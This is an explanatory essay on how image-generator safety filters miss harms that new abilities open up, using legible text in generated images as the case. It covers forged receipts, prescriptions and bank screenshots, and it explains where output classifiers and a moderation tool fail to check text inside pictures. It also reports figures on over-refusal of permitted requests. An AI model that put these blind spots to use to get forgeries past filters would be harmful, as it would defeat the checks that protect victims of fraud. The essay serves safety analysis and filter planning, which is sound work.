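# Safety gaps opened by new AI capabilities, with legible text in generated images as the case

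## How image generators are filtered, and how a new ability leaves a gap

An image generator is an AI system that makes a picture from a written request. Companies that offer one to the public add filters because some people ask for pictures the company does not want to produce, such as sexual images or gore. Each filter covers the harms its designers had in mind. When the generator later gains a new ability, it can produce new kinds of harmful pictures that nobody designed a filter for. One such ability is text rendering, which is writing readable, correctly spelled words inside a picture.

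Suppose someone asks two image generators for a photograph of a shop receipt. The older model returns a strip of paper covered in marks that only resemble letters, while the recent one returns a receipt with a shop name, a list of items, prices that add up and a date. Both models have the same two filters, one for nudity and one for graphic violence. Both pictures pass, as they should under those filters, because neither shows nudity or violence. However, an employee could use the legible receipt, but not the garbled one, to claim false expenses.

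Both models are plausible. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) note in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* that early diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, could not write legibly. By March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* listed "reliably incorporating text into images" among the abilities of ChatGPT's then-new image generator. A fake receipt depicts nothing objectionable, but it is harmful because of what it lets someone do. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 669 test requests for image generators, calls this functional visual harm. Its other examples include a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow.

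### The layers of the safety stack

The safety stack is the set of protective layers around a model, from the request to the finished image. OpenAI describes its own stack in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Most of the layers appear in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers an earlier generator.

The first safeguard is to filter the training data. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols, on the principle that a model is bad at drawing subjects that rarely appear in its training data. Broad filters for sexual imagery had also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so the company loosened them and added narrower ones. Filtering suits harms tied to a subject that can be removed, but it doesn't suit forgery, because models learn to write from ordinary receipts, letters and street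 signs. None of these is harmful on its own, and removing them all would take away the useful ability to produce legible text along with the ability to forge documents.

The next layer is the chat model, which in ChatGPT talks with the user and decides whether to call the image generator. It can refuse if the user states a bad purpose anywhere in the conversation, but it has no image to check yet and can only guess at unstated purposes. OpenAI tested its 2025 stack on thousands of conversations from red teamers, people a company recruits to attack its product before release. With the filters alone, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that to 97.1%, but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 94.1% to 85.6%.

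A prompt filter checks a request before the generator makes an image. In 2023, prompt filters used classifiers and lists of blocked words, and ChatGPT also rewrote requests, for instance to remove the names of public figures. But the picture may contain more than the request does. OpenAI reported that innocent words could describe a forbidden scene and that some harmless requests produced suggestive pictures. Text rendering widens this gap between request and picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode in which the system searches the web and turns a basic request into a researched image. Such an image can contain sentences that were not in the request, and a prompt filter cannot check them because they are written after it runs.

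Only the output filter checks the finished image, which it does before the user sees it. It can't determine how the image will be used, because a receipt made as a film prop can be identical to one made for an expenses claim. In 2023 OpenAI's output filters were image classifiers for particular kinds of content. Since 2025 the company has also used a safety reasoning monitor, a model that reads both text and images and checks them against a written policy. Such a monitor can read the receipt, but it still needs a policy that covers receipts.

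Account enforcement is the last layer, and it acts after the user has received the image. To catch biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated review of past conversations with human review, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. This layer can detect a series of requests that look harmless one at a time. But it depends heavily on signals from earlier layers, so a user whose receipts never trigger a filter builds up no record. Reviewers cannot fill this gap by browsing images, because people now create 4 billion a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The remaining source of information is outside complaints, which arrive after someone has noticed a fake.

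### A filter built for one harm

DALL·E 3's output classifier for sexual imagery is old by now, but OpenAI described how it was built in unusual detail, and those details show what such a filter can respond to.

It has two parts. The larger is CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that roughly records what the picture shows. OpenAI left this encoder unchanged and trained only a small scoring model on top. The scoring model uses the list to produce a single score for how likely the picture is to be "racy", the company's word for content with possible nudity or sex.

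To train the scoring model, the team needed many pictures with correct labels. It first gave each picture the label that a text filter had assigned to the request. When a flagged request produced a harmless picture, this method wrongly labelled the picture as sexual in the training set. So the team ran the pictures through Microsoft's commercial image-checking service, inspected 1,024 of them by hand to learn which confidence scores it could trust, and used those scores to relabel the set.

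Pictures with only a small offensive area were a further problem, so the team made training examples of them. It took 100,000 harmless pictures, cut out a region covering a fifth of each, and pasted part of a sexual picture into the hole. A classifier trained only on these might have learned to detect the pasted rectangle itself, so the team also made copies with another harmless picture in the same place. On a test set of 64 difficult offensive pictures, the earliest version of the classifier had detected one (1.6%). The pasted examples raised the detection rate from 48.4% to 64.1%. The rate reached 78.1% when the classifier scored three crops of each picture and kept the highest score, instead of scoring only the centre.

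All of this careful work sharpens a single distinction, between sexual and non-sexual images. Training gives weight to whatever in CLIP's numbers helps to predict the label, and little or none to the rest. Any receipts in the training set would have been labelled "harmless" whether their totals were true or invented. The meaning of the text therefore didn't help to predict the label, and nothing in training would have taught the classifier to respond to it. The encoder is also frozen, so the scoring model cannot recover a digit that CLIP's numbers do not record. A centre crop also removes the top and bottom of a tall receipt, where the shop's name and the total usually appear.

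Filters built on CLIP do react to some written words, however. Kumar and colleagues tested the standard filter of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, on pictures containing offensive words. It flagged up to 46% of them, depending on which model had made the pictures. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which ties pictures to language. A filter like DALL·E 3's might well respond to an obscene word in large letters, because CLIP places that word near sexual pictures, but it would not catch a made-up taxi fare this way.

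### Harm surface and coverage gap

The harm surface of a capability is the set of harmful uses that it makes possible or easier. For text rendering, it includes fake receipts, false official notices, invented screenshots of conversations, and instruction sheets for dangerous tasks. The definition includes "easier" because forgers had photo editors long before image generators. A generator adds to the harm surface when it lets people do the same thing faster, more cheaply or with less skill.

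The coverage gap is the part of the harm surface that no existing policy, test or filter addresses. An unenforced rule does not count as addressing a harm. A new ability enlarges the harm surface on the day of release, but coverage grows only when somebody adds or extends safeguards, apart from accidental coverage of the kind that CLIP provides.

Gaps differ in where the chain from rule to filter breaks, and this decides what the repair consists of.

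**No policy names the harm.** Fake receipts are an example. OpenAI's 2025 addendum recognised that rendering text brought new risks, such as images containing instructions for making weapons. Its risk areas were child safety, artists' styles, public figures, bias, erotic content, violent or hateful imagery, and instructions for illicit activities, but not forged documents. The moderation tool that OpenAI offers free to outside developers scores content in thirteen categories, and none of them is for forged documents either. A company's general terms of use may still forbid fraud, and OpenAI holds its users to such terms, but these are rules for customers and don't give a classifier a category to score. The position today is harder to tell from outside. The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* include a row for "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", which could cover forgery,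 but no row for forgery itself. To close a gap like this, a company first has to decide what to forbid, which is difficult because most pictures of receipts are harmless.

**A policy covers the harm, but no filter detects it.** One example is a slur painted on a wall in an otherwise ordinary street scene. Existing rules against hateful language clearly cover the slur. Yet when Kumar and colleagues tested two filters made for nude and violent scenes on pictures with offensive words in them, both filters missed more than half of the pictures from each of five generators. The developer can keep its policy but lacks a detector for offensive words in images.

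**OpenAI's moderation tool checks typed text, but not images, for advice on wrongdoing.** *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced an "illicit" category for such advice. The category worked only on text, and the company said it was working to extend image support to more categories. The table in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still marks the category "Text only", as does the current guide. The tool scores a page of shoplifting instructions for illicit advice if a developer submits it as typed text, but OpenAI states that the category's score is 0 if the developer submits only a picture of the page.

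A zero of that kind means that the tool did not check, but it looks the same as the zero for a clean picture. The tool's reply includes a field listing which types of input each score applies to, so a developer who reads that field, and not only the overall flag, can tell the two apart. The gap is limited, because the tool's category for self-harm instructions accepts images and ChatGPT has its own monitor for the pictures it generates. It affects outside developers who rely on the moderation tool alone. Much of the repair is a matter of connecting existing software. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the words in an image into ordinary text, could pass that text to the existing text filter.

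### Inability as an unplanned safeguard

For years none of these gaps did much damage, because the generators could not produce legible text. This inability was an unplanned safeguard, and developers' risk assessments came to rely on it. When red teamers tried to make official documents with DALL·E 3, OpenAI reported that the model had "limited ability" to produce convincing ones and that other software was still more effective. The system also refused a request for a birth certificate, which was a deliberate safeguard. The testers judged the risk from diagrams of chemical and biological weapons to be minimal because the pictures were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and anyone building such a weapon would also need materials and equipment.

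These conclusions were sensible for the model the testers examined, but they depended on its mistakes and would hold only as long as models kept making them.

Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest how much protection poor rendering provides. They sent the same harmful requests to 11 recent generators and had three AI judges score each picture from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it followed the request and how fully it realised the harm. Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest requests, at 0.45%, and only 17% of its pictures scored above 4 for harm. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4%, and 95% of its pictures scored above 4. Refusals cannot explain that difference, because the generator that refused more also had the larger share of high harm scores. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between average faithfulness and average harm was 0.96. When they compared individual pictures, holding the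 generator and request constant, the quality of text and data had the strongest link with realised harm of the aspects they examined, at 0.44.

Part of the 0.96 comes from the study's design. Every request in the set is harmful, so a picture that follows its request faithfully will nearly always be scored as harmful, and the same judges gave both scores. The scores also measure how usable a picture looks, not whether it deceived or hurt anyone. Still, the overlap between faithfulness and harm is more or less the mechanism at issue. A generator that tries to comply with a harmful request is safe only to the extent that it fails, so each improvement in rendering makes it less safe.

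Nothing in the stack detects the loss. A deliberate safeguard has a team that maintains it and a test that shows when it fails. If the nudity filter broke, its detection rate on a set of nude pictures would drop and somebody would investigate. When a generator starts producing legible text, that rate does not change, because the test set contains no receipts. The share of blocked requests does not change either, and a legible receipt is counted as a harmless picture. An overall safety score has the same limitation. OpenAI tests its stack on requests meant to break its rules "across all safety categories we track", so a harm outside those categories cannot lower the score. The company does notice the improvement in text, but as a feature that customers want and launch announcements advertise.

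The published record on forged documents shows how an assessment can lapse in this way. In 2023, OpenAI had red teamers test whether its model could forge official documents, and it reported a reassuring result that depended on the model rendering text poorly. The 2025 model rendered text reliably, but its addendum had no section on official documents. OpenAI may have tested them without saying so, but the public documents contain no finding to replace the one from 2023.

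OpenAI did repeat its test of weapon diagrams on a better model, after an earlier model had passed partly because its output was wrong. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, it tried to elicit infographics that would help a beginner make dangerous substances and showed the results to a bioweapons expert. In a limited number of cases, the expert found them accurate enough to give possible novice uplift, meaning help that lets someone without training do a dangerous task they otherwise could not. No filter had raised an alarm before this test. OpenAI already had a biological safety policy, so it wrote a version for images and set its monitor to apply it.

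## Forecasting when generated text becomes usable

If garbled text prevents forged receipts, a developer needs some idea of when image generators will start producing legible text. By the end of 2022, researchers had already worked out why the generators misspelled words and had measured several ways to reduce the errors. It was harder to predict how gains in spelling single words would lead to usable whole documents.

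### Why early generators misspelled words

An image generator of that period had two main parts. A text encoder turned the request into lists of numbers, and an image model drew a picture from them. Before the request reached the encoder, software split it into tokens, which are chunks of text that occur often, and replaced each with an ID number. A common word is usually a single token, so the encoder received one number for it and no information about its letters.

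OpenAI's DALL·E 2 had this problem. According to *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper that introduced it, the model had to see each token written out in its training images before it could learn to draw that token.

*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) tested text encoders without any pictures, by training models to spell out words and then testing them on new ones. With T5-XXL, the encoder in Google's Imagen generator, the model spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. Training the encoder itself further raised the score on the rarest words from 65% to 90%, but on the most common words only from 66% to 68%. Rare words consist of smaller tokens that recur in other words, so a model can learn their spelling from examples, but it gets no such help with a common word that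 is a single token. With ByT5, an encoder that reads text byte by byte and so receives the individual letters, the model spelled 98% of common words correctly.

Using a much larger language model also worked. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), also took tokens as input, but it spelled at least 99% of English words correctly. Liu and colleagues could not say where in its training text it had learned to spell. They considered models with over 100 billion parameters too large for most uses.

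### From single words to full pages

Three Google papers from 2022 each tested a different change. In May, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) reported that enlarging Imagen's text encoder improved its pictures more than enlarging its image model did. The paper measured general quality and how well the pictures matched the request, not spelling, so the result was only an indirect hint about legible text.

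In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (June 2022), Yu, Xu and colleagues compared four sizes of an image generator called Parti, all trained on the same data. They scored picture quality by how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better. The score fell from 14.1 at 350 million parameters to 10.7 at 750 million, 8.1 at 3 billion and 7.2 at 20 billion. The last step improved the score least, but in one comparison the 20-billion model could write "Very Deep Learning" correctly on a road sign and the 3-billion model could not. Even the largest model often got a few characters wrong in simple requests, and each published comparison showed the best of 16 attempts, as ranked by another model.

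In December, Liu and colleagues changed the encoder. They trained generators on the same data for the same number of steps, some with T5 and some with encoders that receive letters, and had each draw 2,000 one-word signs, which OCR software then read. Compared with earlier results, their best reported accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. With a purely letter-based encoder, the pictures followed other parts of the request less well. Adding a small letter-based encoder alongside T5 avoided most of this problem and made the encoder only 4.8% larger. The remaining errors were mostly dropped, repeated or merged letters, which the team attributed to the image model.

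The next large change was to generate images inside a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* announced this for GPT-4o in March 2025 and presented accurate text as a selling point. OpenAI had trained the model on online images and text together. It did not publish how much of the improvement came from this training, though a large language model can plausibly contribute the kind of spelling knowledge that PaLM had learned.

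After that, developers competed on rendering dense pages and other scripts. Google released Nano Banana Pro in late 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and said it had made significant gains in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. The new system could also check its own images. In September, OpenAI released Images 2.5, which it described as more accurate at infographics.

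*UltraText Bench* (2026) shows the size of these steps. It tests models with 432 requests for text-heavy pictures, including receipts, invoices, forms and certificates. An AI judge compares each picture with the required text and rates it from 0 to 100, mostly for whether the text is correct, complete and legible. The English requests average about 490 characters at the easiest level and 2,390 at the hardest, while the hardest Chinese requests average 740. OpenAI offers its image generators to developers under the name GPT Image. Boogu-Image-0.1-Base is the best openly available model in the test.

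| Generator | English, easiest | English, hardest | Chinese, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 75.8 | 37.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 97.3 | 77.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | 84.2 | 57.7 | 83.2 |

These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct characters, and the judge gave full marks to at least one image with degraded small print. Still, the hardest English pages went from mostly unusable to nearly perfect within three OpenAI models.

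An older test, LongText-Bench, showed almost none of this. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) lists English scores of 0.956 for GPT Image 1 and 0.960 for GPT Image 2, though the Chinese score rose from 0.619 to 0.961. Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextCanvasBench* that the English part mostly uses passages of a few dozen words. GPT Image 1 could already write those, so the score had almost no room to rise. Anyone watching only the English score would have concluded that English text rendering had stopped improving in 2025.

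Published overviews also lagged behind new models. In March 2026, *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues) reported that all 14 models tested, which dated from 2025 or earlier, struggled with text-heavy images such as screenshots and infographics. In April, the month Images 2.0 came out, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) still called text rendering the weakest ability of nearly all evaluated models.

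### From correct words to flawless documents

If a generator gets each word right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a document of *n* words is flawless with probability *p* to the power *n*. For a 100-word document, that is about 0.6% at *p* = 0.95, 37% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999.

If the error rate halves with each new version of the generator, from 8% of words to 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the share of flawless 100-word documents rises from 0.02% to 1.7%, 13%, 37% and 61%. Someone who tests single words sees accuracy rise from 92% to 99.5%, with a smaller gain each time, even as documents go from almost always flawed in the first two versions to mostly flawless in the fifth.

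But the generator doesn't have to succeed on the first attempt. Yu and colleagues picked the best of 16 pictures for their comparisons, and a forger can do the same. The table gives the per-word accuracy at which a person has an even chance of getting a flawless document. The word counts are only examples.

| Document | On the first attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt, 40 words | 98.3% | 92.4% |
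| Official letter, 100 words | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| Instruction sheet, 500 words | 99.9% | 99.4% |

For the letter, 16 attempts raise the tolerable error rate from 0.7% of words to 3.1%. If the error rate halves with each version, a forger who makes 16 attempts succeeds about two versions earlier than a test with one picture per request would suggest.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but in practice they are not. Errors can cluster, which makes flawless documents more common than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, a generator might write 95% of its documents perfectly and the rest as gibberish. Its word accuracy would be about 95%, but 95% of its documents would be flawless, not 0.6%. Errors can also repeat from one attempt to the next, which makes retrying less useful. Liu and colleagues generated four images of each word, and their T5 generators misspelled at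 least 10% of common words in all four. Their ByT5 generators did not misspell any common word in all four. The ByT5 errors were scattered, so another attempt had a good chance of avoiding them.

Accuracy also depends on how much text the picture contains. *HiDream-O1-Image* reports that on CVTG-2K, a test with two to five separate pieces of text per picture, GPT Image 1's word accuracy was 0.878 with two pieces and 0.822 with five. For the newer model in *LLaDA-Image* (2026), accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.857. A value of *p* measured on short signs is therefore too optimistic for a full page. This effect may be fading in the best models. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues kept four key facts per scene fixed and increased the surrounding text from 256 to 1,024 characters. Accuracy on those facts fell by 22.9 points for Boogu's model and 12.6 for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, but by only 3.1 for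 GPT Image 2, and rose by 1.0 for Nano Banana Pro.

The OCR software used to check the images also makes mistakes. When it reported a misspelling in an image from Liu and colleagues' largest ByT5 generator, the word was actually correct 34% of the time. If a third of the errors behind a 94% score are false, the true accuracy for single words is only slightly higher, at 96%, but the predicted share of flawless 100-word documents rises eightfold, from 0.2% to 1.7%.

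The problem is worse for current models. GPT Image 2 scores 0.90 on CVTG-2K, from which the formula predicts one flawless 100-word document in about 37,000. The AI judge in *UltraText Bench* gave full marks on every rating to 84% of the same model's pictures, most of which contain more than 100 words or the Chinese equivalent. These two figures can't both be good estimates of how often the text is flawless. OCR may misread decorative lettering, and an AI judge may miss small mistakes. A developer should check how accurate either tool is on real documents with known text before putting its output into the formula.

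### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers disagree about whether AI abilities really appear suddenly, and most of the debate has been about language models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that developers can predict a model's average error on its training task from its size, data and computing power, but not which specific abilities it will have. One of their examples was three-digit addition in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On this view, a developer may discover a harmful ability only after building or releasing the model.

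*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) responds that many such jumps come from the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, the same all-or-nothing rule as for the flawless document. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

Scores for current image generators also rise by a larger factor when the scoring is strict. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of deliberately hard image tasks, has a strict and a relaxed score. Between Google's original Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, the relaxed score rose from 15.3 to 40.0, a factor of 2.6, while the strict score rose from 5.5 to 23.9, a factor of 4.3.

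Later work has complicated the reply. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their error on the training task instead of their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues returned to the question in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They found that multiple-choice results are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model assigns to the particular wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one.

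For someone planning safeguards, the two sides conflict less than they seem to. The jump in usable documents can be real even if accuracy on single words improves smoothly, because the person checking an expenses claim may well reject a receipt with one garbled word. The all-or-nothing score is the right one for judging danger, but partial credit can show progress while nearly every document still fails.

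Partial-credit scoring may not always give enough warning. On the hardest English pages, the *UltraText Bench* ratings did give some, rising from 38 to 77 to 99 across three OpenAI models. On the hardest Chinese pages, they went from 9 to 18 to 99. A forecaster who had seen only the first two Chinese scores would have expected years of further work. This is weak evidence that the ability appeared suddenly, because OpenAI has not published how it changed the size, design or training data between these models, and it may just have added much more Chinese text. An outside forecaster would have missed the jump in either case. OpenAI was in a better position to predict it because it could have tested unfinished versions of GPT Image 2 during training.

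### A procedure for early warning

The calculation can be turned into a routine that a developer runs for each new generator.

1. **Choose the task a misuser needs done.** For a false expenses claim, this is a receipt on which the shop, the date and the amounts are right. An error in the returns policy at the bottom may not matter. The distinction changes the result a great deal. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues gave GPT Image 2 about 71 out of 100 for reproducing the complete text, but in their separate test of key facts the model got 189 of 192 right. A developer who set the threshold by complete text would put the danger too far in the future.

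2. **Set the accuracy the task requires.** This should allow for repeated attempts and for simple repairs. At 98% accuracy per word, 13% of 100-word letters are flawless, but 40% have at most one wrong word, which a forger could fix in a photo editor.

3. **Track the error per word across model sizes and checkpoints.** Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training. On a logarithmic scale, an error rate that keeps halving at regular intervals forms a straight line, which is easy to extend. Parti's four sizes would have suited this well, but Yu and colleagues illustrated the differences in text with example pictures and did not report a spelling rate for each size. The test needs documents of realistic length, in each language the product supports, and it needs replacing once scores approach the maximum.

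4. **Start work on filters before the error reaches the threshold.** Suppose a company needs the time between two releases to write a policy, collect examples and train a filter, and wants one more release as a margin. If errors halve with each release, it should start when the error is four times the threshold. For the 100-word letter and 16 attempts, that means starting at about 12% of words wrong instead of waiting for 3%.

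Extrapolating a trend works only while the model is built in roughly the same way, so the developer also has to watch for changes that could break the trend. Moving image generation into a language model was one such change, and new training data is another. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen-Image did better than the other models on textual graphics, and they pointed to its use of synthetic training images made for text-heavy pictures. A company that orders such data knows months in advance that it is trying to improve text, and can tell its safety team then.

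The tools around an image generator also affect how well it renders text. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a system in which language models direct image generation. Using GPT-6 instead of Nvidia's Nemotron models as the language model raised the system's CVTG-2K score from 89.6 to 92.5. A test of the image model alone would have missed this gain, so the developer should test the complete product, including any step that checks and corrects the generated text.

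### What could have been foreseen in 2022

By December 2022, researchers had published the cause of most misspellings in generated images and an easy remedy that needed no new invention. Parti's results had shown that larger models rendered text better. The harm was foreseeable too, since Liu and colleagues warned that their work could help people create "fake signs and other misleading images containing visual text".

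Nobody could have predicted from this evidence when generated text would become usable. All of Liu and colleagues' generators had trouble with longer passages, and the team expected that fixing the remaining errors would require unspecified changes to the image model. Nobody had published a series of error rates for whole documents, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Nothing in these papers indicated that image generation would move into general language models, or that dense Chinese text would improve so abruptly.

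Putting the 2022 figures straight into the formula would have raised the alarm too early. With 94% of words right, a 40-word receipt comes out flawless 8% of the time, and there is a 76% chance of getting at least one flawless receipt in 16 attempts. Actual generators did far worse, because the 94% was measured on single common words in large letters on a sign. A false alarm of this kind does little harm if the first response is small. A policy on forged documents and a set of test requests would have stayed useful however long generators took to improve, whereas a filter trained on the garbled receipts of 2022 would probably have needed retraining. The sensible course would have been to write the policy and the tests immediately, and to build the filter when some of the test documents started to come out readable.

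## Listing the harms that legible text makes possible

Before a developer can write a policy on forged documents and a set of test requests, it has to decide which harms they should cover. "Fake documents" is too vague a category, because a rule against them would forbid film props and sample invoices but would not cover images containing slurs or dangerous instructions. A useful list includes particular kinds of images, the people who act on them, and what somebody loses as a result.

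### From an ability to a list of harms

The developer can state the new ability in a sentence, such as "the model can now write a page of correct text inside a picture", and then work through four questions.

1. What can the picture now stand in for? With legible text, the answers include receipts, tickets, prescriptions, certificates, official notices, screenshots and manuals.
2. Who relies on the genuine article? For a receipt, it is the person who approves expenses claims.
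3. What does that person do on seeing it? The approver pays the claim, often without contacting the shop.
4. Which rule or filter applies today? The answer should name a specific policy, and a filter that somebody has tested on pictures of this kind.

The third question separates harmful imitations from harmless ones. A fake restaurant menu is as easy to make as a fake receipt, but hardly anyone pays out money on seeing a menu, so it can stay off the list. The answer also gives a rough idea of severity, because some actions are harder to undo than others. Filling a fake prescription is harder to reverse than reimbursing a false expense, since somebody may already have swallowed the drug.

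The questions suit forgeries better than other harms. An instruction sheet stands in for a manual, but it need not deceive anyone, since the reader may want exactly what it contains. The person who gets hurt may be someone else. A slur on a sign doesn't imitate anything people rely on. To catch these cases, the developer can go through its rules for typed text and ask whether each kind of forbidden text could now appear in an image. A company that runs a chatbot can do this quickly because it has already written those rules.

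### Five functions and ten risk domains

For FVH-Bench, Zhu and colleagues sorted harmful pictures in two ways, and a developer can use the result as a checklist. The first is by function, meaning how the picture supports the harm. There are five functions:

- Action enablement helps someone understand, plan or carry out a harmful act. One published example is a hospital-style handout whose decision tree steers people with serious symptoms towards staying at home.
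- Evidence fabrication produces false material that people may treat as a record, a credential or proof. In one example, a laboratory certificate passes a water sample although the measurements printed on it exceed the limits.
- Interface simulation imitates a digital interaction, such as a chat, a notification or an account page, to support deception or abuse.
- Authority mimicry makes a misleading claim look as if an institution or a professional stands behind it.
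- Persuasive packaging presents harmful content in a way that promotes it or helps it spread to a particular audience.

The functions overlap. The handout borrows a hospital's authority, but the team filed it under action enablement, presumably because the decision tree gives people instructions. Each request in a test set needs one main label, but a developer listing harms can put the same harm under more than one function, because the repetition causes few problems.

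The other way to sort the harms is by risk domain, meaning the safety issue at stake. Four of the ten domains concern direct harm: physical hazards and violence, chemical and biological risks, self-harm and substance misuse, and dangerous medical advice. Another four concern fraud and abuse of platforms: financial fraud, forged identities and credentials, cyber abuse, and public disinformation. Of the last two, one covers hate, extremism and harassment, and the other covers sexual content and exploitation.

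Crossing the functions with the domains gives a grid of 50 cells, which mainly helps a developer get from a harm it has thought of to others it has not. A fake receipt, for example, combines the function of evidence fabrication with the domain of financial fraud. Keeping that function but changing the domain to medical advice gives a false laboratory result, changing it to disinformation gives a "leaked" memo, and changing it to harassment gives a police record with a real person's name on it. Some cells will stay empty. Zhu and colleagues instructed the language model that planned their requests not to force a combination just to even out the numbers.

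Action enablement and authority mimicry are the most common functions among the 669 requests, and medical advice is the largest domain. These counts don't rank the categories by danger, and the team did not try to match how often people make such requests in practice.

### Five items on the grid

The table places five pictures on the grid. Its last two columns use the gaps described earlier and the rules OpenAI had published when it launched its new image generator in March 2025.

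| Picture | Function and domain | Who acts, and who loses | Existing rule | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop receipt | Evidence fabrication; financial fraud | An approver pays the claim, and the employer loses the money | General terms of use only | No policy names the harm |
| Medical prescription | Evidence fabrication; forged credentials | A pharmacist hands over the drug, and whoever takes it may come to harm | General terms of use only | No policy names the harm |
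| Bank-app screenshot | Interface simulation; financial fraud | A seller hands over goods for a payment that never arrives | General terms of use only | No policy names the harm |
| Chemistry infographic | Action enablement; chemical risks | A reader follows the steps, and people nearby may be hurt | Rule against instructions for weapons and other illicit acts, in text and images | The moderation tool for outside developers checks typed advice but not pictures of it |
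| Slur on a sign | Persuasive packaging, loosely; hate | Nobody needs to act, and the people it insults are harmed | Rules against hateful content, in text and images | Filters miss the written word |

Receipts, prescriptions and screenshots present the same kind of safety gap, but they need different rules. Few people have an innocent reason to want a realistic, filled-in prescription, and most of those who do, such as someone training pharmacists, could use a copy marked "specimen". A developer could therefore forbid unmarked prescriptions without inconveniencing many legitimate users. A similar rule for receipts would annoy many more people, including designers and shopkeepers who want a sample of their own layout.

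Even a good rule may not catch the fake receipt. Zhu and colleagues count a picture as fabricated evidence only if it presents a claim that could serve as evidence, contains visible signs that the claim is false or misleading, and packages the claim as usable proof. Such signs include conflicting fields, impossible values and an explicit purpose of forging evidence, but looking like a document is not enough. The water certificate meets the second condition because its numbers contradict its verdict. A fake receipt whose prices add up correctly may contain no such sign, so any evidence of fraud has to come from the conversation or from how someone later uses the picture. The bank screenshot has the same difficulty, because an ordinary payment record does not establish abuse by itself under these conditions.

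The slur fits the grid badly because persuasive packaging covers a slur on a poster designed for sharing, but hardly one painted on a wall in the background of a street scene. The team built the test set to complement existing work on offensive words in pictures, so this is not a fault in it. But a developer who relied on the five functions alone could leave slurs off the list, which going through the existing rules for typed text would have prevented.

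### What OpenAI listed in March 2025

OpenAI also started from its model's new abilities and named three that brought new risks: transforming uploaded pictures, producing images that can pass for photographs, and following detailed instructions. It included text and instructional diagrams in the third.

OpenAI identified weapons instructions as a risk of letting the model write text in images, but it did not publicly identify forgeries as one. The addendum does not mention receipts or screenshots, and its results tables have no row for forged documents. Of the five pictures in the grid, it clearly covers only the chemistry infographic. Its rules on hateful images cover extremist propaganda and hate symbols but do not mention written slurs.

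OpenAI tested the instruction sheets much less than older categories of harm. It reported results on 1,266 examples from human red teamers for violent, abusive or hateful imagery and 364 for erotic content, but only 25 for instructions for illicit activities. The system avoided forbidden output in 99.9% of those 25 cases. A single failure would have lowered a simple pass rate to 96%, so OpenAI presumably averaged several attempts or graded scores. Still, 25 examples are too few to show that failures are rare. A system that failed on 11% of such requests would pass 25 in a row about one time in twenty. The automated tests were more informative because they used 309 examples. The system scored 97.2% on them, not counting the chat model's own refusals.

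OpenAI's testing method made it hard to discover harms that its policies had missed. For the automated tests, it generated conversations from its existing policies to probe each part of them. This checks how well the system applies a policy but cannot reveal that a policy is missing. The scoring also counted refusing a permitted request as an error, so if no policy covered fake receipts, a system that refused to make one would have been penalised.

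The human red teamers had more freedom. OpenAI gave them priority topics, chosen after internal tests of the model's capabilities, which included the published risk areas. The red teamers may also have tried forged documents.

### How much other methods find

Fake receipts are an easy harm to list in 2026. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) points out that people struggle to foresee harms they have not yet observed, even ones that look predictable afterwards. A developer therefore has reason to use more than one method for identifying harms. The established methods have different starting points, which largely determine the harms they find.

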